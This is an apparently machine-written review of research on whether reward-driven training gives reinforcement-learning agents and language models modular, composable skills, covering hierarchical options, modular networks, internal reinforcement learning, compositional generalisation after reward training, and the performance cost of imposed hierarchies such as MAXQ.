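One option with enough exploration did as well as eight without it. The same pattern appeared in neural networks that controlled a moving point in similar rooms. With a standard bonus for varied behaviour, one option was best, and each increase in the number of options made the agent slower.

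This undermines much, but not all, of the evidence that option-critic finds useful parts. Bacon and colleagues saw faster recovery when the goal moved, which is closer to what people want from reusable skills. Liu and Jing kept the goal in one place, so their explanation has not been tested on that result.

### What hierarchy adds once exploration is matched

Researchers had long suspected that hierarchy mainly helps agents explore. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

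They considered four explanations. A higher level that decides every ten steps faces a shorter problem, which might make learning easier. It also explores in longer, more consistent movements. Finally, it chooses places to go rather than forces on joints, and these more meaningful decisions could help with learning or exploration.

To separate hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration, Nachum and colleagues trained a non-hierarchical "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse. When its value estimates used rewards summed over several steps, it matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks and fell short in the simplest maze. The researchers then gave non-hierarchical agents exploration methods modelled on hierarchy, and these agents became competitive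 with hierarchical ones.

The study shows that high scores on these tasks are poor evidence of useful internal structure. It provides less evidence about whether reward alone produces such structure, because the most successful hierarchical method gave its lower level a separate reward for approaching a target position. The designers also chose to describe targets with map coordinates.

Later work at a much larger scale supports only part of this conclusion. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on NetHack for 30 billion steps. A hierarchical agent rewarded only for game score performed about as well as a non-hierarchical agent. A hierarchical agent with one option rewarded for score and another for health did better than both.

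When Henaff and colleagues added the health reward to an ordinary agent's score, the agent did no better, probably because fighting lowers health and the combined reward discouraged it. Separate options let the agent fight at one time and recover at another. In a smaller test, the agent had to fight a horde of zombies and periodically retreat to a temple to heal. The agent with separate options kept improving, while the others stalled after about five kills.

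Henaff and colleagues also tried options without hand-written rewards. One option received the task reward. The others were rewarded for visiting states that let a second network identify which option was running. This agent learned more slowly in the two smaller tests but reached a similar final score. Designers therefore don't have to name the skills, but in these experiments they did have to supply some objective that made the skills differ. The benefit may have come partly through exploration, as it seemed to in the later NetHack agent that mixed five rewards.

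### Modules that fail to specialise

Besides options, a network's parts can be modules, with a router that sets how much each contributes to the output. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether such modules divide the work sensibly when the task has a known structure. The tasks involved prediction rather than reinforcement learning, but here too the network received only one overall measure of success.

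Each task contained between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest kind, the network received two numbers and a label for the rule. One rule might return twice the first number plus the second, and another the first number minus the second. The network had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule.

Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a monolithic network
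- a modular network whose router saw both the numbers and the label
- a modular network whose router saw only the label
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

They also measured how evenly the networks used their modules. One of their scores looks at the least-used module:

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

Here R is the number of modules and p(m) is the average share of the work that module m does. With four modules, an even split gives a score of 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, while a module that does 5% of the work raises the score to 0.8. A score of 1 means at least one module is never used.

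Among about 20,000 trained networks, those with rules already assigned to modules performed best most of the time, especially when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat monolithic ones, but often by a small margin. The learned assignments left some modules underused and gave others several rules, and both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased. Showing the router only the label helped slightly.

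These networks could have adopted the ideal arrangement, and it would have improved their performance, but training did not produce it. This fits the training claim, but it also suggests that the difficulty is not specific to reward, since these networks were trained on correct answers instead. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each network, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

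A newer experiment on control tasks supports the same conclusion. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, built networks of simulated spiking neurons with one group of neurons for each action. The groups were less distinct when only the task reward shaped the connections than when a learning term also favoured activity within groups. Adding this term raised the average return over training by 65 to 87 points on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The designers had assigned each group its role, so the division into parts did not have to emerge from reward.

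### Learning rules that leave other parts alone

A specialised module may still be hard to retrain without affecting other modules. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked which learning rules update separate decisions independently. Their criterion is roughly that, given what the agent already knows, the update to one decision should carry no information about the update to another.

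Suppose separate modules fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal in the corridor. Someone then moves the goal, so only the last module needs to change. On its next attempt, the agent fetches the key, opens the door, walks to the goal's old location and receives no reward.

A basic policy-gradient method compares the return from the whole attempt with an expected return. Because the attempt went badly, the method makes every action in it less likely, including fetching the key and opening the door. One-step methods such as Q-learning update each estimate using only the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. For the first two decisions, that value has not changed, so the modules that made them stay the same and only the last module's estimate falls. The lower value can spread back to the other modules on later attempts.

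Chang and colleagues proved that policy-gradient methods do not meet their criterion, but that some one-step methods do when the agent never makes the same decision twice in an attempt. In their experiments, the one-step methods adapted with less data when only a few decisions in a sequence had to change.

Both kinds of method maximise the same reward, so whether an agent can relearn one part alone depends partly on the learning rule. The result also assumes that the decisions have separate parameters, which is not the case in a monolithic network.

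### Changing goals and costly connections

Evolution also selects for a single measure of success, and simulations of it have produced modular networks under certain conditions. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved small logic circuits and neural networks. One goal for the circuits was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under a fixed goal, evolution usually found circuits that worked but had no clear division. The researchers then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one, with OR in place of AND. Circuits now evolved that calculated the two XORs separately and combined the results at the end. This arrangement let them adapt to each switch by changing only a small part.

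Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, evolved modular networks under a fixed goal. They selected networks both for performance and for having fewer connections. These networks were more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and they adapted faster to new goals.

Some writers on AI alignment have used these results in the search for selection theorems, which John Wentworth proposed in a 2021 essay. These would be general results about the kinds of agent that a selection process, such as evolution or the training of a network, tends to produce. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and others applied this idea to modularity, and their candidate causes included changing goals and connection costs. If such a theorem held for ordinary training, people could predict when a network would contain separate parts that they might be able to study one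 at a time.

The simulations do not prove a general result, and they used random mutation on very small networks. Gradient descent changes all of a network's weights together and may not favour the same solutions. Mittal and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of rules throughout, and the networks still specialised poorly, so variety alone does not seem to produce specialisation. Perhaps it matters that Kashtan and Alon's goals shared subproblems and changed one at a time.

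### Abstract actions in a network trained to predict

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (December 2025) reported that reusable parts came from training networks to predict what other agents would do next. They used reward only later.

The agents had to visit coloured squares in a given order while avoiding walls and other colours. One version of the task used a 7 by 7 grid, and the other used a simulated four-legged robot, which the network controlled through the forces on its eight joints. The training data recorded what expert agents saw and did, but not any rewards or which squares the experts were trying to reach.

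In the grid, a subgoal was a pair of colours to visit one after the other. There were four pairs, and each training task was a sequence of three. The test task was a sequence of six, and none of its transitions from one pair to the next had appeared in training. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise.

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained probes on the grid-world network to identify the subgoal the recorded agent was pursuing. Probes are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. The probes became more accurate as the agent's movements revealed its subgoal, and they worked well from the middle layers onwards. The network had learned to represent subgoals that lasted many steps, even though it had only predicted one step at a time.

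A probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore also changed the activations directly. They added a small controller for each subgoal at a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

where e is the list of activations passing through that layer and U is a table of numbers learned for one subgoal. Switching on a controller made the network head for that subgoal. Switching on several in the right order solved the new, longer tasks with a high success rate, both in the grid and with the robot, and without retraining the network itself. This is strong evidence of compositionality, although at this stage people were choosing the controllers.

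### Finding the skills without labels

The next step was to find the controllers without telling the system what the subgoals were. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to improve its predictions by adjusting its activations. The metacontroller describes each adjustment by a short code, which it updates by

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a proposed new code and βₜ is a switch with a value between 0 and 1. The old code stays in place when βₜ is near 0, and the new one replaces it when βₜ is near 1. During this training the metacontroller had access to the whole recorded sequence, including later steps. A penalty limited how much information it could pass through the codes.

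The switch learned to stay close to 0 for long periods and jump to 1 when the recorded agent changed subgoals. It learned this without a penalty for switching, unlike the option-critic agents with a deliberation cost. The codes corresponded to actions such as "go to blue", and they still worked when the researchers changed the layout or the timing of the switches.

Freezing the first network was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, most settings of the information penalty produced a single switch at the start and no useful division afterwards. This resembles the option that takes over the whole task, but it arose from prediction, without reward.

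Kobayashi and colleagues introduced reward only at this stage. A new policy learned to choose the codes, and each code stayed active until the switch triggered a new one. This method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, reached a high success rate on the test tasks, while the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes.

| Method | Outcome on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | high success rate |
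| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained network's actions | failed |
| Internal reinforcement learning with a new code at every step | failed |
| Internal reinforcement learning with both networks trained together | failed |
| CompILE, an earlier method for finding skills in recorded behaviour | failed |

Ordinary fine-tuning used a version of GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on reward. The pretrained network completed the test task by chance only about once in a million attempts, so GRPO almost never had a success to learn from. By comparison, an agent that had four perfect subgoal skills and chose among them at random six times would succeed once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

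Better exploration explains only part of the result. The agent that chose a new code at every step also had a high success rate at the start, but it failed to improve. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that longer actions make it easier to work out which decisions led to the reward, because the agent makes fewer of them. Nachum and colleagues had found that this kind of benefit, to learning itself rather than to exploration, was modest in their tasks.

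### What prediction and reward each contributed

The skills came from training on prediction, which taught the network to represent subgoals before it received any reward. A policy then learned from reward to put these existing skills in a new order. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that reward alone will produce reusable parts, but it does show that an agent can use them while maximising a single, very sparse reward. This counts against a general conflict between reward maximisation and reusable parts.

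The data and the design also helped prediction produce these skills. The recorded agents were pursuing a small set of subgoals, so their behaviour was divided into pieces that were useful for a predictor to recognise. Data without such clear subgoals might not yield such clean skills. The designers also added the switch and the limit on information, and froze the first network. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage because they designed the tasks to have this subgoal structure, and they leave larger models to future work.

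The comparison also leaves out a network that learned the easier tasks from reward. Kobayashi and colleagues judged that a network trained from scratch on reward had practically no chance of learning their test tasks, so they had no successful one to examine. A fairer test of the training claim would train a network with reward on the three-subgoal tasks, perhaps with some reward for partial progress, and then search it for controllers in the same way.

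Kobayashi and colleagues cite studies of networks that learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, entirely through reinforcement learning. These networks developed internal planning routines that unfold over several steps. Reward can therefore produce organised computation inside a network, though nobody has shown that it reliably produces skills that can be extracted, relabelled and reused.

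## Does reward training teach language models to combine skills?

Researchers can also test the training claim on language models, which learn many skills from text before reinforcement learning starts. The question is whether the models then learn to combine those skills when rewarded. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 had conflicting results. The researchers rewarded different problems, which explains much of the conflict.

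Nearly all these experiments use a simple outcome reward. A program checks the model's final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever reasoning came before it. In GRPO, the algorithm that Kobayashi and colleagues also used, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

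If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Rewarding pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings. One deletes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "tihess" gives "tihes" and then "sehit". The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did. It first learned them one at a time from worked solutions. The researchers then split the functions into two sets, trained the model further on one and tested it on combinations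 of functions from the other.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reward for pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model rewarded for single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, so it had learned the individual functions. The model rewarded for pairs of functions could chain functions it had only learned singly, and it solved about 15% of four-function problems.

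The imitation method, called rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce its own correct solutions. It checks final answers the same way as reinforcement learning but doesn't train on wrong attempts, which may explain the gap. For example, a model that fails to remove the vowels from a string still gets the right answer when the string has none. Both methods reinforce the mistake in that case, but reinforcement learning also discourages it when it leads to a wrong answer.

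The researchers had another language model classify the errors on three-function problems. After reward training on single functions, the trained model usually ignored all but one function or misread how the functions fitted together. After reward training on pairs, it no longer ignored any functions, and its main error was to follow the right plan but get one function wrong.

On problems with five functions, the reward-trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. On easy problems, the lead shrank as both models got more attempts. Some researchers argue that reward training only makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find with enough attempts. If so, the lead should have shrunk on the five-function problems too.

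The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of both string functions and Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reward training on string functions, including pairs of them, it solved 35%, despite receiving no reward for Countdown. Reward training on single string functions raised the figure only to about 20%, and a model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

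### Rewarding each skill separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found much less evidence of combination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics problems at a time, each needing one of two skills, and tested it on problems that needed both. In one pairing, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

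x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

Reward training produced large gains on many separate skills, including nearly 70 percentage points on problems about rotating polygons, but mostly gains of about 6 points or none on problems that combined two skills. Two closely related pairs improved more, by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing either skill with a similar one substantially reduced the gain.

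Yuan and colleagues suggest the combinations failed because the training never rewarded combining anything. Their results for single functions support this. But the string problems state which functions to apply and in what order, while the *OMEGA* problems require the model to work out how two methods fit together. A model that is good at following a chain of instructions might still fail at that.

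### Single operations against sequences

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They used standard ways of storing data in a computer, such as lists, search trees and hash tables, because a program can check every answer exactly. They represent each problem as a graph in which every node is one use of a skill and every arrow carries a result to the step that needs it. This gives three levels of composition:

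- A single-skill chain repeats one operation, such as inserting ten values into a tree one after another.
- A multi-skill chain mixes operations, such as insertions and deletions, so the model must also switch between skills.
- A branch-merge graph has branches that the model works through separately and then combines.

For the branching task, the model built a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list in half and then merges summaries of the halves. Each summary includes the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers. In the list −5, 3, 4, −1, the largest sum is 3 in the left half and 4 in the right half. The largest sum overall is 3 + 4 = 7, from a run that crosses the middle. To find it, the model has to recall results from both branches, and one of them may be far back in its working.

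The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on whole sequences, for the same number of steps. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depended only on the final list. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. For sequences, length means both the initial size of the data and the number of operations.

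Training on sequences of operations improved performance on those sequences and preserved or improved performance on single operations. When models were trained on single operations instead, they often improved at those operations but gained little on sequences.

| Level | Effect on sequences of training on single operations | Effect on sequences of training on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | marginal gain | clear gain |
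| Multi-skill chain | little or no gain | clear gain |
| Branch-merge graph | little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | large gain, but a steep fall on longer problems |

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains. The model trained on single operations performed about as well as the untrained model no matter how many times a problem switched between insertion and deletion, so it had not learned to handle the switches.

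One weakness of the comparison is that the copy trained on sequences got more practice at each skill in the same number of steps, because a sequence contains many operations. The extra practice can't explain the branching result, because every copy was already almost perfect at the single operations in that case.

He et al. also compared reward training, which rewarded only the final answer, with supervised fine-tuning on multi-skill chains. For the fine-tuning, they wrote templates for correct step-by-step solutions, filled them in with a program and trained a model to imitate them. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the trained lengths, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where the reward-trained model kept more of its accuracy.

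The model trained on sequences also handled more lopsided trees and denser or sparser graphs than those it was trained on. It improved only modestly on tasks that required a new skill, such as building a tree from points in two dimensions. In a pilot test of software tool calls, training on requests that needed one call again transferred poorly to requests that needed several. This is a fairly easy test of composition, because calls such as looking up the weather in different cities do not depend on one another.

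### Why practice on single steps falls short

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by compounding errors. Let ε be the model's error rate on the single operations it practised. They prove that

probability of failing a sequence ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well the practice covered the situations that arise in sequences. For a sequence of T steps that the model has some chance of completing, C is at least T, and it equals T only if each situation is as common in practice as it is in sequences. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the model then fails at most 20% of the time. If some of the situations are five times rarer in practice than they should be, C is at least 100, and the formula guarantees nothing.

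An extreme case shows that the formula can't be improved in general. Suppose a model inserts the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list one at a time, and always gets only the last insertion wrong. It scores 95% when tested on the 20 insertions separately, but always fails when tested on the whole sequence.

Each additional level of composition makes coverage harder. Switching from deletion to insertion gives the model intermediate results that it may rarely have seen during training. In a branching problem, the model may have to choose among several steps that are ready at once. Single-operation problems never contain this choice, so the guarantee does not extend to branching problems, even for a model that performs every operation perfectly.

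Going from sequences to single operations is easier because the first step of a sequence is itself a single operation. If a mistake on the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that completes 90% of sequences correctly must get at least 90% of first steps right, however long the sequences are. This guarantee extends to separate single-operation problems only if they resemble the first steps of sequences.

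The proof also assumes that a model performs an operation as accurately within a sequence as it does alone. The string experiment suggests that this is too optimistic. A model with 90% accuracy on single functions should get about 0.9² = 81% of pairs right if its errors were independent and a function's difficulty did not depend on what came before. Yuan and colleagues measured less than 25%. Unfamiliar intermediate strings may account for part of the shortfall, but the error analysis shows that the model often wasn't following the chain. Rewarding the model for correct pairs taught it to follow the chain, a separate skill from applying each function accurately.

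### New arrangements and longer problems

Solving a longer chain and combining skills in a new way are slightly different abilities. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested them separately using Countdown. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, giving most of the reward for a correct expression and a small part for the right format. They drew each solution as a tree, with an arithmetic operation at each branching point.

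The models improved on longer puzzles. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. To test new arrangements, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. Before training, the smallest model could already write these patterns, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. It learned when to use them without receiving any reward for them.

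Some arrangements remained difficult. When the smallest model's final answer to a four-number puzzle divided one number by an expression containing the other three, it was correct 61% of the time, compared with 88% when each side of the division contained two numbers. An example of the harder arrangement is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which makes 24. A model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "8 ÷" before writing the expression in brackets.

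Reward training may strengthen easy combinations more than hard ones. Park and colleagues found signs of this in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second subtask made up 35% of the two-subtask proofs in the model's supervised training data, but 29% of those it produced after reward training.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by linking them into chains. In one example, X is the answer to the first problem, which is 7. Y is 6 less than X and replaces the number 1 in a second problem, so the model has to solve the first problem to solve the second. They trained Qwen3 models on either the original problems or the same number of chained ones, and averaged the models' scores over six benchmarks.

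| Model | Original problems | Chained problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| 14 billion | 37.5 | 40.9 |
| 30 billion | 29.2 | 40.7 |

With more data and a gradual move from single problems to chains of two and then three, the smallest model reached 36.4.

These gains may not all come from learning to combine skills. During ordinary training, the 4-billion-parameter model soon solved about three quarters of the problems on every attempt, so it could learn nothing more from them. Chaining these problems makes them harder, so the model can learn from them again. Comparing chained problems with single problems of equal difficulty would help show how much the chaining itself contributes.

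### When rewarding combinations is not enough

So far, models have learned to combine skills when the rewarded problems required it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report an exception. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with symbols in place of digits. They first trained one copy on ordinary problems of two to five steps, and another on those plus two-part problems, in which the second part used the answer to the first. They then rewarded both copies for solving problems with three to five parts. Only the copy trained on two-part problems improved, and it improved substantially.

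| Study | Combined examples added before reward training | Rewarded problems | Effect on combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | single functions | very little |
| Yuan and colleagues | none | pairs | large gain |
| Sun and colleagues | none | separate skills | mostly little or none |
| He and colleagues | none | single operations | little or none |
| He and colleagues | none | sequences | clear gain |
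| Park and colleagues | none | puzzles with several operations | clear gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | two-part problems | three to five parts | large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none | three to five parts | none |

Whether the rewarded problems require combining skills explains every row except the last. The most likely explanation for the last row is that the model almost never succeeded by chance. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both right and wrong answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in the string experiment's 16 attempts, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 1% chance in the arithmetic experiment's eight. The string experiment also started with pairs, while the arithmetic experiment went straight to chains of three or more. Rewarding two-part problems first, in the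 copy of the model that had never seen any, would test this explanation.

In another of their experiments, reward training taught a model to choose between methods it already had, but did not teach it a missing one. A copy that had learned to work both forwards from the start of a problem and backwards from its result went from 47% to 96% on longer problems, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. A copy that knew only the forward method went from 57% to 58%.

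Ma and Anand are more sceptical about reward in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026). They trained Qwen3 and Llama models to write programs from a library of simple operations, and found that the models learned to combine operations from supervised fine-tuning. Reward training preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples with no shortcut taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. This makes the condition about rewarded problems more specific, because a problem can appear to need several steps and still have a shortcut. For example, a model can solve the problem of flipping an image twice by leaving the image alone, without learning to combine anything.

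In all these experiments on existing language models, nobody knows exactly what the models learned from their original text. Llama and Qwen had probably been trained on computer code containing many nested functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a network from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarding only correct final answers. After reward training, the network solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, it improved early and then levelled off. This supports the view that reward can build new combinations, although the network had already been trained on chains of simple rules.

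Ringstrom and Schrater's agent doesn't need this training, because it can chain two options as soon as it has a kernel for each. Language models rewarded for separate skills mostly could not chain them. But once a model had learned to chain one set of string functions, it could chain others that it had learned only individually. A language model therefore seems able to learn chaining from a single outcome reward and then apply it more widely.

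### Combined behaviour and separable parts

These studies measure compositionality in behaviour. The researchers checked final answers, sorted written solutions by method or drew the expressions as trees. They did not look for separate parts inside the networks, so the results provide little evidence about modularity.

One could test for modularity by retraining the string model so that func_16 did something new. In a modular model, every combination containing func_16 would change to match, and all the others would stay the same. Kobayashi and colleagues came closer to such a test in their work on internal reinforcement learning, by switching individual skills on and off inside a network.

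The models' written working makes it even harder to tell whether the network separates skills internally. A model that solves a string problem step by step can write down the result of one function before it starts the next. The text then connects the steps, much as the final state of one option becomes the starting state of another, so the network may not need to separate the skills internally. An engineer could read or correct the intermediate string if the model actually relies on its written steps, but might not be able to replace one function without affecting the others.

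## What imposed structure costs in performance

Training on reward does not reliably give an agent separable parts, so designers who want them usually have to build them in. Doing so may lower the reward the agent obtains. An unrestricted agent could follow any policy that a fixed hierarchy allows. In practice, the loss depends on how much reward the hierarchy rules out and whether an unrestricted agent would have found a better policy in the time available.

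### The nearest door

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in the next room and loses 1 for every step. Two doors connect the rooms.

| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Second door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A designer divides the task into two skills, leaving the room and walking to the goal. If the designer trains the robot on the first skill alone, the robot learns to use the first door because that is the quickest way out. It then needs 13 steps instead of 9.

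Dietterich uses a similar maze in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* to distinguish two standards of optimality. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. Here it takes 9 steps, because the hierarchy allows the leaving skill to use the second door. A recursively optimal policy only has to be the best at each subtask, given the skills that subtask relies on. The 13-step route meets this weaker standard.

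Dietterich's method, MAXQ, splits the value of choosing a skill into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the whole task, a is the skill the robot starts in state s, V is the expected reward while using the skill, and C is the expected reward from the end of the skill to the end of the task. For the first door, V is −3 and C is −10. For the second, V is −5 and C is −4. Training the leaving skill alone maximises V regardless of C.

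Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality, because a skill that ignores its context is easier to learn and reuse. Suppose the first room has 25 squares and the goal could be on any of 25 squares in the second. A skill for leaving by the nearest door needs 25 decisions, one for each square it might start from, while a skill that takes the goal into account needs 625, one for each combination of starting square and goal.

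The designer can recover the lost steps by giving the leaving skill an extra reward at each door, equal to the value of the rest of the journey. With −10 at the first door and −4 at the second, the totals become −13 and −9, and the skill learns to use the second door. But if the goal then moves to a place 2 steps from the first door and 12 from the second, the journey takes 17 steps with the adjusted skill and would take only 5 with the original. The adjustment improved performance by making the skill depend on the rest of the task, which made the skill less modular.

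Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that finds the right rewards automatically. It starts with guesses, then alternates between solving the subtasks and updating the guesses. This leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Another option, from *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), is to pass the relevant facts to the skill as parameters. The leaving skill could take the destination as an input and use it to choose a door. A designer can limit this to the skills where it matters and leave the rest independent.

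A badly chosen hierarchy can waste far more than four steps. In Dietterich's maze, a designer might define the second skill as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. The shortest way to finish is then usually back through a door, so the robot walks back and forth between the rooms forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes this, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

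Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best unrestricted one. If the robot has only a ready-made skill for leaving by the nearest door, it needs at least 13 steps. Letting it choose single actions as well removes this limit, but also gives it more choices to explore, which may slow learning.

Klissarov and colleagues compare deciding whether to use a hierarchy to choosing a programming language. A programmer with plenty of time and only one task might do best in assembly language, which gives precise control over the hardware. Most programmers accept slower programs because they can write them faster, and most large projects would be infeasible otherwise. A hierarchy offers a similar trade-off if it suits the task.

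### Comparisons on control tasks

Experiments can show whether the faster learning outweighs the lost flexibility. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, 2022) simulated an animal that moves around a grid and has to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to their targets. Each level falls slowly, and each corner of the grid is rich in a different resource. They compared a monolithic agent with a modular one, each with about 1.09 million adjustable weights. The monolithic agent had one network, which learned from a reward for all four levels combined. The modular agent had a network for each level and took the action with the highest total value across the four.

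The monolithic agent improved when it spent longer exploring at random at the start of training. The modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one module's goal provides exploration for the others. When the agent looks for water, for example, the food module learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

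Adding up the values of separate Q-learning modules can trap an agent, as in the three corridors with fruit. That did not happen in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because the discount factor was only 0.5. They chose this value because it worked best for the monolithic agent, so this choice did not favour the modular one.

They also fixed one level at 20, above its target of 5, halfway through training to test how the agents coped with a sudden change. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the monolithic agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

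The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. The monolithic agent's reward was the decrease in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is a level's distance from its target. Each module's reward was the decrease in its own d². Suppose every level is 1 unit from its target and the agent corrects one of them. The monolithic agent earns √4 − √3, or about 0.27. If another level is stuck 15 units from its target, the same correction earns only about 0.002, whereas the module responsible earns 1 in both cases. The stuck level therefore removed almost all of the monolithic agent's incentive to look after the others. Simply adding the four squares would have avoided this. The test shows that separate rewards protect a designer from a bad way of combining them, but it does not show that a single network was the problem.

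The group's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various environments. The modular agents also performed well as the number of needs increased.

In a simulated recycling plant, the benefit of modularity depended on how many choices the agent had. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) modelled a plant where a machine sorts material into five containers and two presses turn it into bales. One modular agent chose between two sorting modes. The other could wait or use either press on any container, which gave it 11 actions. The monolithic agent made both decisions at once, so it had 22 actions, and its reward was the sum of the modular agents' rewards.

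At first, all the agents could choose impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy. They learned badly and ended with negative scores, but the modular pair did better than the monolithic agent. When the researchers blocked impossible actions, every agent improved greatly and the monolithic agent finished slightly ahead. A simple set of rules beat them all in both conditions. The rules were to use the sorting mode that suited the most common material and to empty the fullest container whenever a press was free.

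Each agent trained for only 100,000 steps, so the modular pair had twice as much training in total. The researchers also trained each agent from only one random seed, so a different run might have reversed the small difference in the second condition. They acknowledge that their rules may suit this simulated plant unusually well. Still, the most interpretable controller also performed best, so interpretability did not reduce performance here.

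*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) compared a modular agent with two monolithic ones on a task that involved finding food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. The modular agent had separate parts for sensing, direction and memory, and four controllers for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. An arbiter learned how much influence to give each controller. The monolithic agents were a recurrent network, which has a memory, and a feedforward network, which does not. All three agents had between 438,000 and 477,000 weights and learned from the same reward.

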